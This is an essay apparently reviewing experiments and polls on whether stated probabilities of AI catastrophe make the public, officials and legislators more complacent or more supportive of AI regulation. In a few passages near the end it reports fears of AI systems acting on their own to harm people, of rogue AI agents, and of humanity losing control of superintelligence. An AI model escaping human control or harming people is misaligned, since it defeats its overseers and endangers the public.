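The experiment closest to showing people a high or low p(doom) took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, randomly assigned 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to three groups. One group saw the upper end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was, another saw the lower end, and a control group saw neither. Participants reported how infectious they thought the virus was and how willing they were to take precautions such as social distancing.

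Most participants thought the virus was far more infectious than experts did, so even the upper estimate was lower than many of them had believed. Seeing an estimate partly corrected their beliefs. Higher estimates made people less willing to take precautions, the opposite of what the complacency claim implies. Akesson and colleagues call this the "fatalism effect".

Their explanation is that people see little point in giving up their social lives if they think they will catch the virus whatever they do. The simplest standard model of an epidemic shows why this can be reasonable. Let R be the number of people each infected person infects at the start, and suppose nobody else changes their behaviour. The table shows how much one person gains by halving their contacts.

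| R | Chance of eventual infection with normal contacts | With half the contacts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% | 14 points |
| 2 | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 8 points |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 1 point |

As R increases, the benefit of caution rises and then falls, as does the value of a law that can remove a share 1 − p of a risk p as p increases. People who greatly overestimate R are past the point where the benefit starts to fall, so a lower estimate gives them a stronger reason to be careful.

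Another possible explanation is that some participants thought a virus that spreads so easily must already have infected many people without killing them, and so must be milder than it seems. Also, the main outcome was what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

An American experiment by Hayes and Clerk, summarised in *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, provides further evidence for fatalism. People became more fatalistic after a message arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good, and less fatalistic after an optimistic message about the effectiveness of coping efforts. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports that participants with more fatalistic beliefs were less inclined to support measures against the virus. This second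 finding is only a correlation, and the fatalistic message in the experiment included direct arguments against the measures, unlike a probability stated on its own.

If people react to p(doom) in the same way, seeing a low figure would raise support only among those whose own estimates start very high. Under the p × (1 − p) formula, someone whose estimate falls from 90% to 50% should value a law more. Someone whose estimate falls from 15%, the median in Rethink Priorities' poll, to 5% should value it less, because the benefit drops from about 13 points to 5.

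Fatalism about personal precautions also need not extend to policy. Someone who sees no use in staying home themselves may still want the government to close crowded venues, since a rule that changes everyone's behaviour can slow the epidemic. People can take even fewer personal precautions against an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to infer from this experiment how a high p(doom) would affect support for licensing.

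### Election forecasts

After the 2016 American presidential election, many people wondered whether forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning had kept some of her supporters at home. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested this with a survey experiment and a game.

In the survey, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race in which they would favour one candidate. Some saw her expected share of the vote, some saw her probability of winning, and some saw both. The figures came from the same simulated polls, so an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the probability were, on average, 7 points more certain of the result on a 100-point scale than those who saw only the vote share. When shown an 87% chance, they expected her to get 64.6% of the vote, a landslide, while people who saw the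 equivalent vote share expected 56.5%.

About 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, so the survey had little chance of showing an effect on turnout. The researchers therefore designed a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to one of two teams in each of five rounds. Players saw a forecast of their team's vote share and chance of winning, with both numbers set at random. They could then pay $1 to vote for their team. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

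Players voted less as the odds moved away from 50:50. A 20-point move reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and a 40-point move reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between teams likely to win and teams likely to lose. Likely winners could have abstained out of complacency and likely losers out of fatalism.

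The forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting, but it varied only between 40% and 60%. The estimate is also imprecise, so a forecast of 60% rather than 50% could have reduced voting by up to about 5 percentage points.

Players did not seem to calculate whether their votes would matter. A win was worth $4 more than a loss, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. A chance that high is very unlikely in a large group, but people often voted anyway. In a follow-up with 238 people, the researchers varied the group size they told players, from about 32 to 512 members, and found no detectable difference in how often they voted. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people have only a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, and that this sense weakens when the odds are very high or low.

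The size of this effect gives a rough idea of how much the stated p(doom) might matter. If people's willingness to act on AI followed the same slope, lowering the stated risk from 10% to 1% would reduce that willingness by about 1.5 points, which only a very large study could detect.

### The dispute over turnout

The political forecaster Nate Silver argued that the evidence contradicted the paper's thesis, because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?*, replied that he could find no support for this. But the survey does contain some support, since people who saw an 87% chance of victory put the candidate's chance at only 70% on average. Pew Research Center also noted that the study did not show voters overestimating a candidate's chance of winning.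 Silver is right about the stated probability, and Westwood and colleagues are right that people expected too large a margin, but this does not settle which of those beliefs matters for turnout.

Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities produced more extreme beliefs than margins did, but the format of the forecast had no significant effect on voting-related intentions across four of their studies with a combined 854 people (p = 0.13). A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, would usually reveal a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, so the studies could have missed a smaller effect that was still politically important. In a comment on Gelman's article, Urminsky called an effect on turnout "an intriguing possibility" that neither team's data established. A reply on behalf of Westwood's team argued that intentions are the wrong measure because saying you will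 vote takes no effort.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. By then the result was nearly certain, and no forecast of AI catastrophe can be that certain. In field experiments, telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among those who answered, but postcards had no detectable effect, and many recipients may not have read them.

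Forecasts could also make the leading candidate's supporters more likely to vote. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (2025), a review of research on turnout, cites several studies that found this bandwagon effect. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether forecasts decided the 2016 election.

### How these choices differ from a question about regulating AI

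| Situation | Who bears the loss | What one person's action can change | What acting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski's climate game | The six players | The whole result, if the group is close to its target | Half of a player's money |
| COVID-19 precautions | The person and anyone they infect | Their own risk, unless infection is almost certain | Social contact, though stating an intention is free |
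| Election game | The losing team | Usually nothing | $1 |
| Survey question on AI regulation | Everyone, if catastrophe occurs | Almost nothing | Nothing |

Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting AI regulation, so they can support it as easily at a 1% risk as at 50%. The odds may matter more when acting takes money or effort, as they did when Westwood and colleagues made voting cost $1. Consistent with this, the climate video about damage affected petition-signing and donations more than support for policies.

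The games provide limited evidence about catastrophe because their stakes are small. Losing €40 is unpleasant but arouses little dread, so players are less likely to neglect probability than people who fear extinction.

The probability in Milinski's game also means something different from a published p(doom). In the game, 10% was the chance of loss if the group failed to act, so a lower number made action less valuable. A published p(doom) is often stated without specifying what governments will do. If experts say 5% because they expect strict regulation, a reader who supports regulation less after seeing the figure has misunderstood the forecast. If they mean 5% even without regulation, a fall in support is easier to justify. An experiment could show "5% if governments do nothing" to one group and "5% if governments regulate AI strictly" to another. If support for regulation fell equally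 in both, people would be reacting to the number without considering the policy it was based on.

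## Studies of officials and legislators

Most players in those games were students and online volunteers. Officials and legislators might respond differently to a stated probability, because many work with risk estimates, have advisers to interpret them, and answer to voters, parties or superiors. No published experiment appears to have given officials, legislators or their staff a probability of AI catastrophe and compared their views with those of a control group. The closest evidence comes from experiments on military plans, emails to legislators and aid programmes.

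### Risks in words and in numbers

American intelligence agencies tell their analysts to describe likelihood in words such as "likely" or "remote", partly out of concern that a number makes a subjective judgement look more rigorous than it is. Shendruk makes the same complaint about p(doom). If that concern is justified, numbers should make officials more willing to act on weak evidence.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied 407 national security officials attending advanced military courses. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians. In the main experiment, 208 officials and 1,458 online respondents read about a raid to free hostages held by ISIS, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some read the risks in words and others in equivalent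 percentages. They then rated their support for each action and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. The other 199 officials read only one version of the hostage scenario, with middling odds.

| Respondents | Effect of numbers on support for the hostage raid, middling odds | Effect across all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| First group of officials (208) | −0.92 (p = 0.03) | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
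| Second group of officials (199) | −0.81 (p < 0.001) | Read one scenario only |
| Online respondents (1,458) | −0.98 (p < 0.001) | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Numbers made people more cautious about the raid, the opposite of what the agencies feared. The first group's result is weak evidence by itself, because only about 70 officials read that version and it was one of nine comparisons. But the second group reacted almost the same way, so the effect is probably real for that scenario. Across all three scenarios, the first group barely reacted to the format. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.2, which suggests officials reacted less than the online respondents did.

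Officials who saw numbers were also more willing to delay the decision. In the second group, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had these effects. People given numbers could multiply them, which might explain part of their caution about the raid. With middling odds, there was a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and, if they were, an 80% chance of rescuing them alive. The raid therefore had only a 52% chance of success, but "likely" followed by "very likely" suggests much better odds.

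The researchers also varied the odds. The chance that the hostages were in the building, for example, was 50%, 65% or 80%. Respondents generally opposed the actions when the odds were poor and supported them when the odds were good, so they took probabilities into account. But these were the odds that a particular plan would work. An official can't work out from a p(doom) of 1% or 10% how much a licensing law would help.

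Stating probabilities as numbers could make officials more or less willing to regulate AI. An official deciding whether to approve a powerful AI system might become more cautious if a briefing put the chance of catastrophe at 5% instead of calling it "remote". But if the briefing also gave the odds that a proposed law would work, the official might hesitate over the law or ask for another study first, which would delay regulation even if nobody felt reassured about the risk.

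Expressing probabilities in words can also hide most of the disagreement about p(doom). On the seven-word scale in this experiment, "remote" covers 0% to 14%. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI researchers' 5% and an estimate of 10% would all be called "remote", so an official briefed in those terms could not tell them apart.

### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of about 7,300 American state legislators. Each office received one of six messages at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank. The messages also differed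 in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics.

The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI policy, or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with the control messages. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control offices had engaged, the rates would be 12.8% for offices sent expert information and 13.4% for those sent stories.

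Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are at least as persuasive as expert information. But if engagement was around those levels and each approach went to a third of the offices, the experiment would usually have detected a difference between the two only if it was about 2.7 percentage points or more. One approach could therefore have worked moderately better than the other without the experiment detecting it.

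The experiment measured attention, an early step toward political action. It did not measure legislators' positions on AI bills or their votes, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. It also did not test different probabilities of catastrophe. The results give some reason to think that an expert's estimate could get a legislator's office to read more about AI, but not that a low estimate would make the legislator less likely to support regulation.

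A message can attract legislators' attention without winning their support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, recipients clicked on a fact sheet more often when the email included the sender's own story. But *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. An alarming estimate from someone who has just left an AI company might likewise get legislators to open an email without persuading them to vote for a pause.

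The political scientist Adam Zelizer studied legislators' positions more directly. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center, he describes working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, where he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16. Researchers can compare a legislator's positions on those four bills with those on the other 12, so they learn more from each person. The method would be hard to use for p(doom), because a legislator who heard a figure in a briefing on one AI bill would remember it when considering the next.

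### Good news and bad news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied how much 400 people, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters, trusted new evidence. About 21% were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers and people who run aid programmes. Participants estimated how much school meals or cash payments to families would raise school enrolment. They then saw hypothetical study results that were better or worse than they had expected, and gave new estimates.

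Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight each person gave to the new results (w in the updating formula). After they excluded the most extreme values, the weight was about 0.17 higher for good news than for bad. When they kept only weights between 0 and 1, the difference fell to about 0.08 and was no longer significant.

A low p(doom) is good news to an official who expected a higher one. Suppose officials move their estimates halfway toward a published figure when it is good news, but only a third of the way when it is bad news. A figure of 5% would then lower one official's estimate from 15% to 10% and raise another's from 1% to about 2.3%. In a group split evenly between such officials, publishing the figure would lower the average estimate.

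However, Viscusi's subjects, described earlier, gave more weight to the higher estimate of a risk. The results may differ because Vivalt and Coville's participants were judging the kind of programme many of them worked on and probably hoped would succeed. An official whose job is to attract AI investment might react like those participants, while a safety inspector might react more like Viscusi's subjects.

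Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in these biases between policymakers, the other groups at the banks, and online workers who took the same survey. But the sample included only about 84 policymakers, and the extra weight they gave to good news could have been about 0.3 higher or lower than the online workers' 0.12. The study therefore can't show whether policymakers react as the public does.

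Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculated that a typical participant who had seen six studies would hold a 95% range of plausible effects 31% narrower than the evidence justified. Participants gave precision more weight when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals.

That remedy could backfire with p(doom). An official who reads that 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% may think the risk is known precisely. A sample that large gives a good estimate of the median researcher's opinion, but it doesn't show that researchers can predict a catastrophe.

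### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Outside experiments, officials' support for AI regulation has changed quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

That rise is too large to be sampling error, but this was not an experiment. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and AI received far more news coverage. The share of officials who expected AI to have negative effects overall by 2100 also rose, from 35% to 55%. Greater pessimism may have increased support for regulation, or the same events may have caused both.

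The differences between parties suggest that beliefs about risk only partly explain officials' support for regulation. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but in 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported regulation. By 2023 the gap had halved, with 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans in support. A p(doom) figure that slightly changes officials' beliefs may therefore have little effect on their support for regulation.

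Only 30% of the local officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Those who feel uninformed may rely more on an expert's probability estimate, or they may leave those decisions to state and federal governments.

### The proposed poll of security officials

In 2025 a commenter on an online forum proposed asking American national security officials which measures they would support at each probability of human extinction. The commenter suspected that if the government really believed AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, it would send in the FBI. No such poll appears to have been published.

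The closest study is a survey of 111 current and former national security practitioners, published in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and that 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy in some form. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported it.

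The survey compared respondents' own estimates of the risk with the risk they would accept. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for the general public. The idea came from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether the project should go ahead.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, by 2050. But 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe equaled or exceeded the maximum they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI.

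If both percentages refer to the same people and the same catastrophe, at least 21% of respondents thought the chance was below 5% but still at or above the highest chance they would accept. This is some of the most direct evidence that a low probability need not reassure officials, as the explanation based on thresholds predicts.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The "at or above" group includes people who gave the same number for the risk and for their limit, perhaps because the first answer anchored the second. The 111 respondents were not a random sample of officials, and those most interested in AI risk may have been the most willing to answer 70 questions. Respondents stated their own probabilities rather than reacting to experts' figures. Someone who considers a 3% risk unacceptable could still become less worried after reading that experts estimate 3%, if she had expected them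 to say 10%.

Officials may also be poor at putting numbers on such risks. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the first group of officials to judge the chances of 35 statements about world affairs. Those who answered in percentages chose more extreme values than those who answered in words, and their accuracy scores were 14% worse. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of this gap. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements.

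The survey also did not ask which measures officials would support at a risk of 1%, 10% or 25%. Of the 42 cybersecurity specialists who answered a separate set of questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules on AI's cyber risks, but people can want such rules without expecting a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that strong private support for mandatory regulation has led to few public calls for it, so even an official who finds the risk unacceptable may not press for a law.

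Members of Congress also have reasons to regulate AI that a low estimate of extinction risk would not address. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April meeting at which the discussion turned to existential fears, but members also worried about chatbots handling sensitive government data and AI systems making pornographic images of real people.

### How to reach enough officials

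State legislators are hard to survey. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 of them to answer questions about AI policy in December 2021, and 129 offices did so. An experiment that split those 129 offices into two groups would have a good chance of detecting a difference in support for a law only if it was about 25 percentage points or more. Even if every legislator had answered, the difference would have to be at least 3.3 points, which is larger than the 2.2-point fall in support estimated earlier for members of the public who saw a low p(doom).

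Researchers have better access to officials at military colleges. More than 95% of the officials invited to Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's experiments took part, and Friedman's later study included 1,894 officials. If researchers showed half of a group that size an expert estimate of 1% and the other half no figure, they would usually detect a difference of 6.4 points in support for a law. They could therefore detect a large complacency effect but would probably miss one of 2 or 3 points.

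Based on the earlier estimate for hypothetical probabilities, the forum proposal would need only about 360 officials to compare a 1% chance of catastrophe with a 50% chance. But officers at a military college rarely draft AI laws, so their answers would be only a rough guide to how legislators or regulators would respond.

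## Polls on perceived risk, and polls after public warnings

Pollsters can survey the general public far more easily than they can survey legislators, and they often ask both how dangerous AI is and how strictly governments should control it. People who see more danger tend to want stricter rules. The complacency claim implies this pattern, but so do several other explanations. Polls taken before and after the warnings of September 2026 provide a rough natural test of the claim.

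### Perceived risk and support for restrictions

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. The researchers averaged these four ratings to measure perceived risk. Respondents also rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans.

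Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, politics, exposure to AI and trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. After this adjustment, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were still 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher in support for bans.

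These are strong relationships for opinion research, but they don't show that changing people's perception of the risk would change their policy preferences. Dislike of AI companies could again explain both answers. Consistent with this, people who trusted the companies saw less risk and were less keen on a slowdown. Adjusting for trust removes only the part of the dislike that the trust questions measured.

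Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Agreeing with any of the four risk statements counted as seeing more risk, and agreeing with any of the three statements about bans counted as support, so this habit alone would produce a correlation between perceived risk and support. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causation, and they call for experiments. In the climate experiment described earlier, a video about damage made people more worried but barely changed their support for policies.

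Extinction was also only one of the four dangers, and respondents agreed with it least, at an average of 3.9 compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. If a low p(doom) lowered agreement about extinction by one point and left the other three ratings unchanged, average perceived risk would fall by a quarter of a point. Even if the whole adjusted relationship were causal, support for a slowdown would then fall by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 2,750 people per arm to detect that.

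The relationship between belief and salience looks much weaker. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Since 25% of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI that highly, only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had little to do with ranking AI as a priority. If so, a low stated probability of catastrophe could not reduce AI's salience much, because salience was already low among people who expected extinction.

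### What researchers said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By the next morning, Evan Hubinger had publicly agreed with him and put the risk at over 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, that is, to ensure that AI far more capable than humans does what people intend.

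Others gave similar warnings that month, including Neel Nanda, who gave an estimate of at least 10%. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies built it without better alignment, as Axios reported.

Besides a probability, people who followed this news learned that an insider had resigned in protest, that a senior colleague agreed with him and that the company had no plan. If they became more worried, any of these could be the reason.

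Hubinger's figure may have been lower than many people expected. In 2023, half of American adults put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or more. If people simply moved their estimates towards his, someone who started at 15% and took his figure to mean about 10% would have become less worried. But his deadline was much closer than 2100, and he gave no upper limit. People may also have been alarmed more by who was speaking than by the number.

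### The polls that followed

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity eventually, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. It also reports that 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its possible benefits.

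The 17% who considered destruction almost certain are the people most likely to be fatalists. Comparing their support for a pause with that of people who saw a significant or moderate risk would show whether support is lower among the most pessimistic. The poll already includes both questions, though the result would be only a correlation.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

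Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of development. 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First found higher support for a pause, 48%, in the same month, probably in part because it didn't offer "slow down" as an option. A question like Quinnipiac's would be useful in an experiment on p(doom) because it could show reassured respondents moving from "stop" to "slow down".

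In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

These polls show that Americans were worried and favoured regulation after the warnings, but they do not show that the warnings were the cause. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the Politico poll. The "now" in its headline implies that opinion changed, which a single poll cannot show.

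### Why different questions give different trends

The September polls are hard to compare with the several earlier ones that asked about the end of humanity, because results vary greatly with the wording. Android Central reports an October 2025 survey on whether AI would destroy humanity, and YouGov asked 1,287 British adults about a similar threat well before September.

| Source | When | What people said | Share |
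|---|---|---|---|
| Android Central | October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% of Americans |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% of American voters |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% of Americans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% of Americans |
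| YouGov | Before the warnings | They are concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% of Britons |

The Politico poll can't be soundly compared with either earlier poll, because a person can see a "moderate risk" of something they consider unlikely. Fear of extinction would appear to have more than doubled in three months if the May and June poll were the starting point, but to have risen only 10 points over almost a year if the October 2025 poll were used instead.

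On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both answer "realistic".

Before the warnings, 29% of British respondents were very concerned and 45% were somewhat concerned. This also suggests a ceiling effect, though the "very concerned" share had much more room to rise than the total share concerned.

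### Questions repeated in the same words

One Quinnipiac question, about whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, allows a fairer comparison. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives results from two earlier surveys.

| Survey | More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

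The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, then barely changed over the six months that included the warnings. If each poll reached about 1,200 people, a rise of more than about 3 points between March and September is unlikely. But the question is about daily life. Someone who began in September to fear extinction could still expect AI to be useful at work in the meantime, so this result can't rule out a large change in fear of catastrophe.

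YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A lot else happened in those three years, so the September warnings may explain little of the rise. If they had any effect, it was probably mostly on liberals.

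Politics could also explain the difference. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Donald Trump then returned to office and promoted AI as an economic priority. Liberals may have lost trust in AI partly because he supported it, regardless of what researchers were saying about extinction.

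In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings in September. By late October, privacy and trust were prominent concerns in YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, and half of Britons still used AI every week. Use is a poor measure of support for regulation, because people can use a product and still want the government to control it.

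A better before-and-after comparison could use Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes questions that about 1,300 Americans answered in February and March 2026 and a similar number answered in June and July. In the first survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If another 1,300 people answered that question after the warnings, the comparison would usually detect a change of about 5 points. Several surveys from before September would also show whether opinion was already changing.

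### Other news and earlier trends

Opinion had been turning against AI for months. Semafor reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved in the previous two years. In the Rutgers survey, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and 59% already wanted strict regulation. A September poll would probably have found more hostility to AI than one a year earlier even if Coxon and Hubinger had written nothing.

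Other events also drew attention in September. Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents in introducing its poll. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention company leaders' calls for a slowdown, Trump's objection that China would gain an advantage, and the prominence of data centres in the midterm election campaigns. A voter angry about a new data centre might tell a pollster that AI should slow down without thinking about extinction.

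The warnings may also have changed people's opinions of the companies as much as their opinions of the danger. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, but 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Someone who dismissed Hubinger's estimate as marketing could still support regulation more strongly because the marketing annoyed them.

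Once a warning has reached millions of people, there is no control group that saw all the same news except the warning. People who missed the story are a poor substitute, because those who follow AI news probably had different opinions already. If a survey is under way when the story breaks, pollsters can make a better comparison, between people who answered just before and people who answered just after. This shortens the gap from months to days, which rules out slow trends as an explanation but not other news from the same days.

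### The extinction statement of 2023

Rethink Priorities (2023) ran an earlier pair of polls only seven weeks apart, with 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023 and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June. Between the two polls, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both polls included the same question about how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

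The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities estimated a 52% chance that a randomly chosen person in June was more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, counting ties as half. A 50% chance would mean no difference. The estimate equals a rise of about 0.07 standard deviations, slightly less than polls of this size would usually detect. The estimate's uncertainty range includes no change and a very small fall.

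Even this small rise may not be due to the news. The June poll showed its respondents the statement, and if they read it before the question about worry, the poll itself may have made some of them more worried. But the question about daily life could have missed a change in fear of extinction, as Quinnipiac's could have in 2026. The April poll also came only three weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, so some people may have become more worried before the first measurement.

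Rethink Priorities estimated that about 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, but that 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in daily life. Many people apparently endorsed a global priority without worrying much themselves. The statement gave no probability, so even a clear change in opinion would be little evidence of how people respond to stated probabilities.

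British data from the same year show a much larger change, but the extinction statement may not explain all of it. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports on a question asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, and after six years of tracking the share rose by 10 points. The previous survey was in February 2022, before both the launch of ChatGPT and the extinction statement. Because people could choose only three causes, AI's share may also have risen because they became less afraid of something else, such as a pandemic.

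### Warnings and reassurance

All of these before-and-after comparisons involve alarming news, so they don't directly test whether a widely reported low estimate of the chance of catastrophe would make people complacent. People may react more strongly to bad news than to good, as they did in the experiment on AI's energy use. If the September warnings raised support for regulation by 5 points, an equally prominent low estimate might lower it by only 1 or 2 points, or not at all.

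Trump's dismissal of the danger was the closest thing to public reassurance in September. In the Politico poll, 60% of his voters still saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Support for a pause was 44% among his voters and 58% among hers. Trump may have reassured his supporters, but they may also dislike regulation for other reasons. He also gave a political opinion rather than an expert's probability.

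A low estimate from a forecasting group would probably also get much less news coverage than a resignation at Anthropic, so few respondents in a national poll would have seen the estimate. If one in ten had seen it and became 5 percentage points less likely to support licensing, national support would fall by half a point. Detecting that drop would take two polls of about 157,000 people each.
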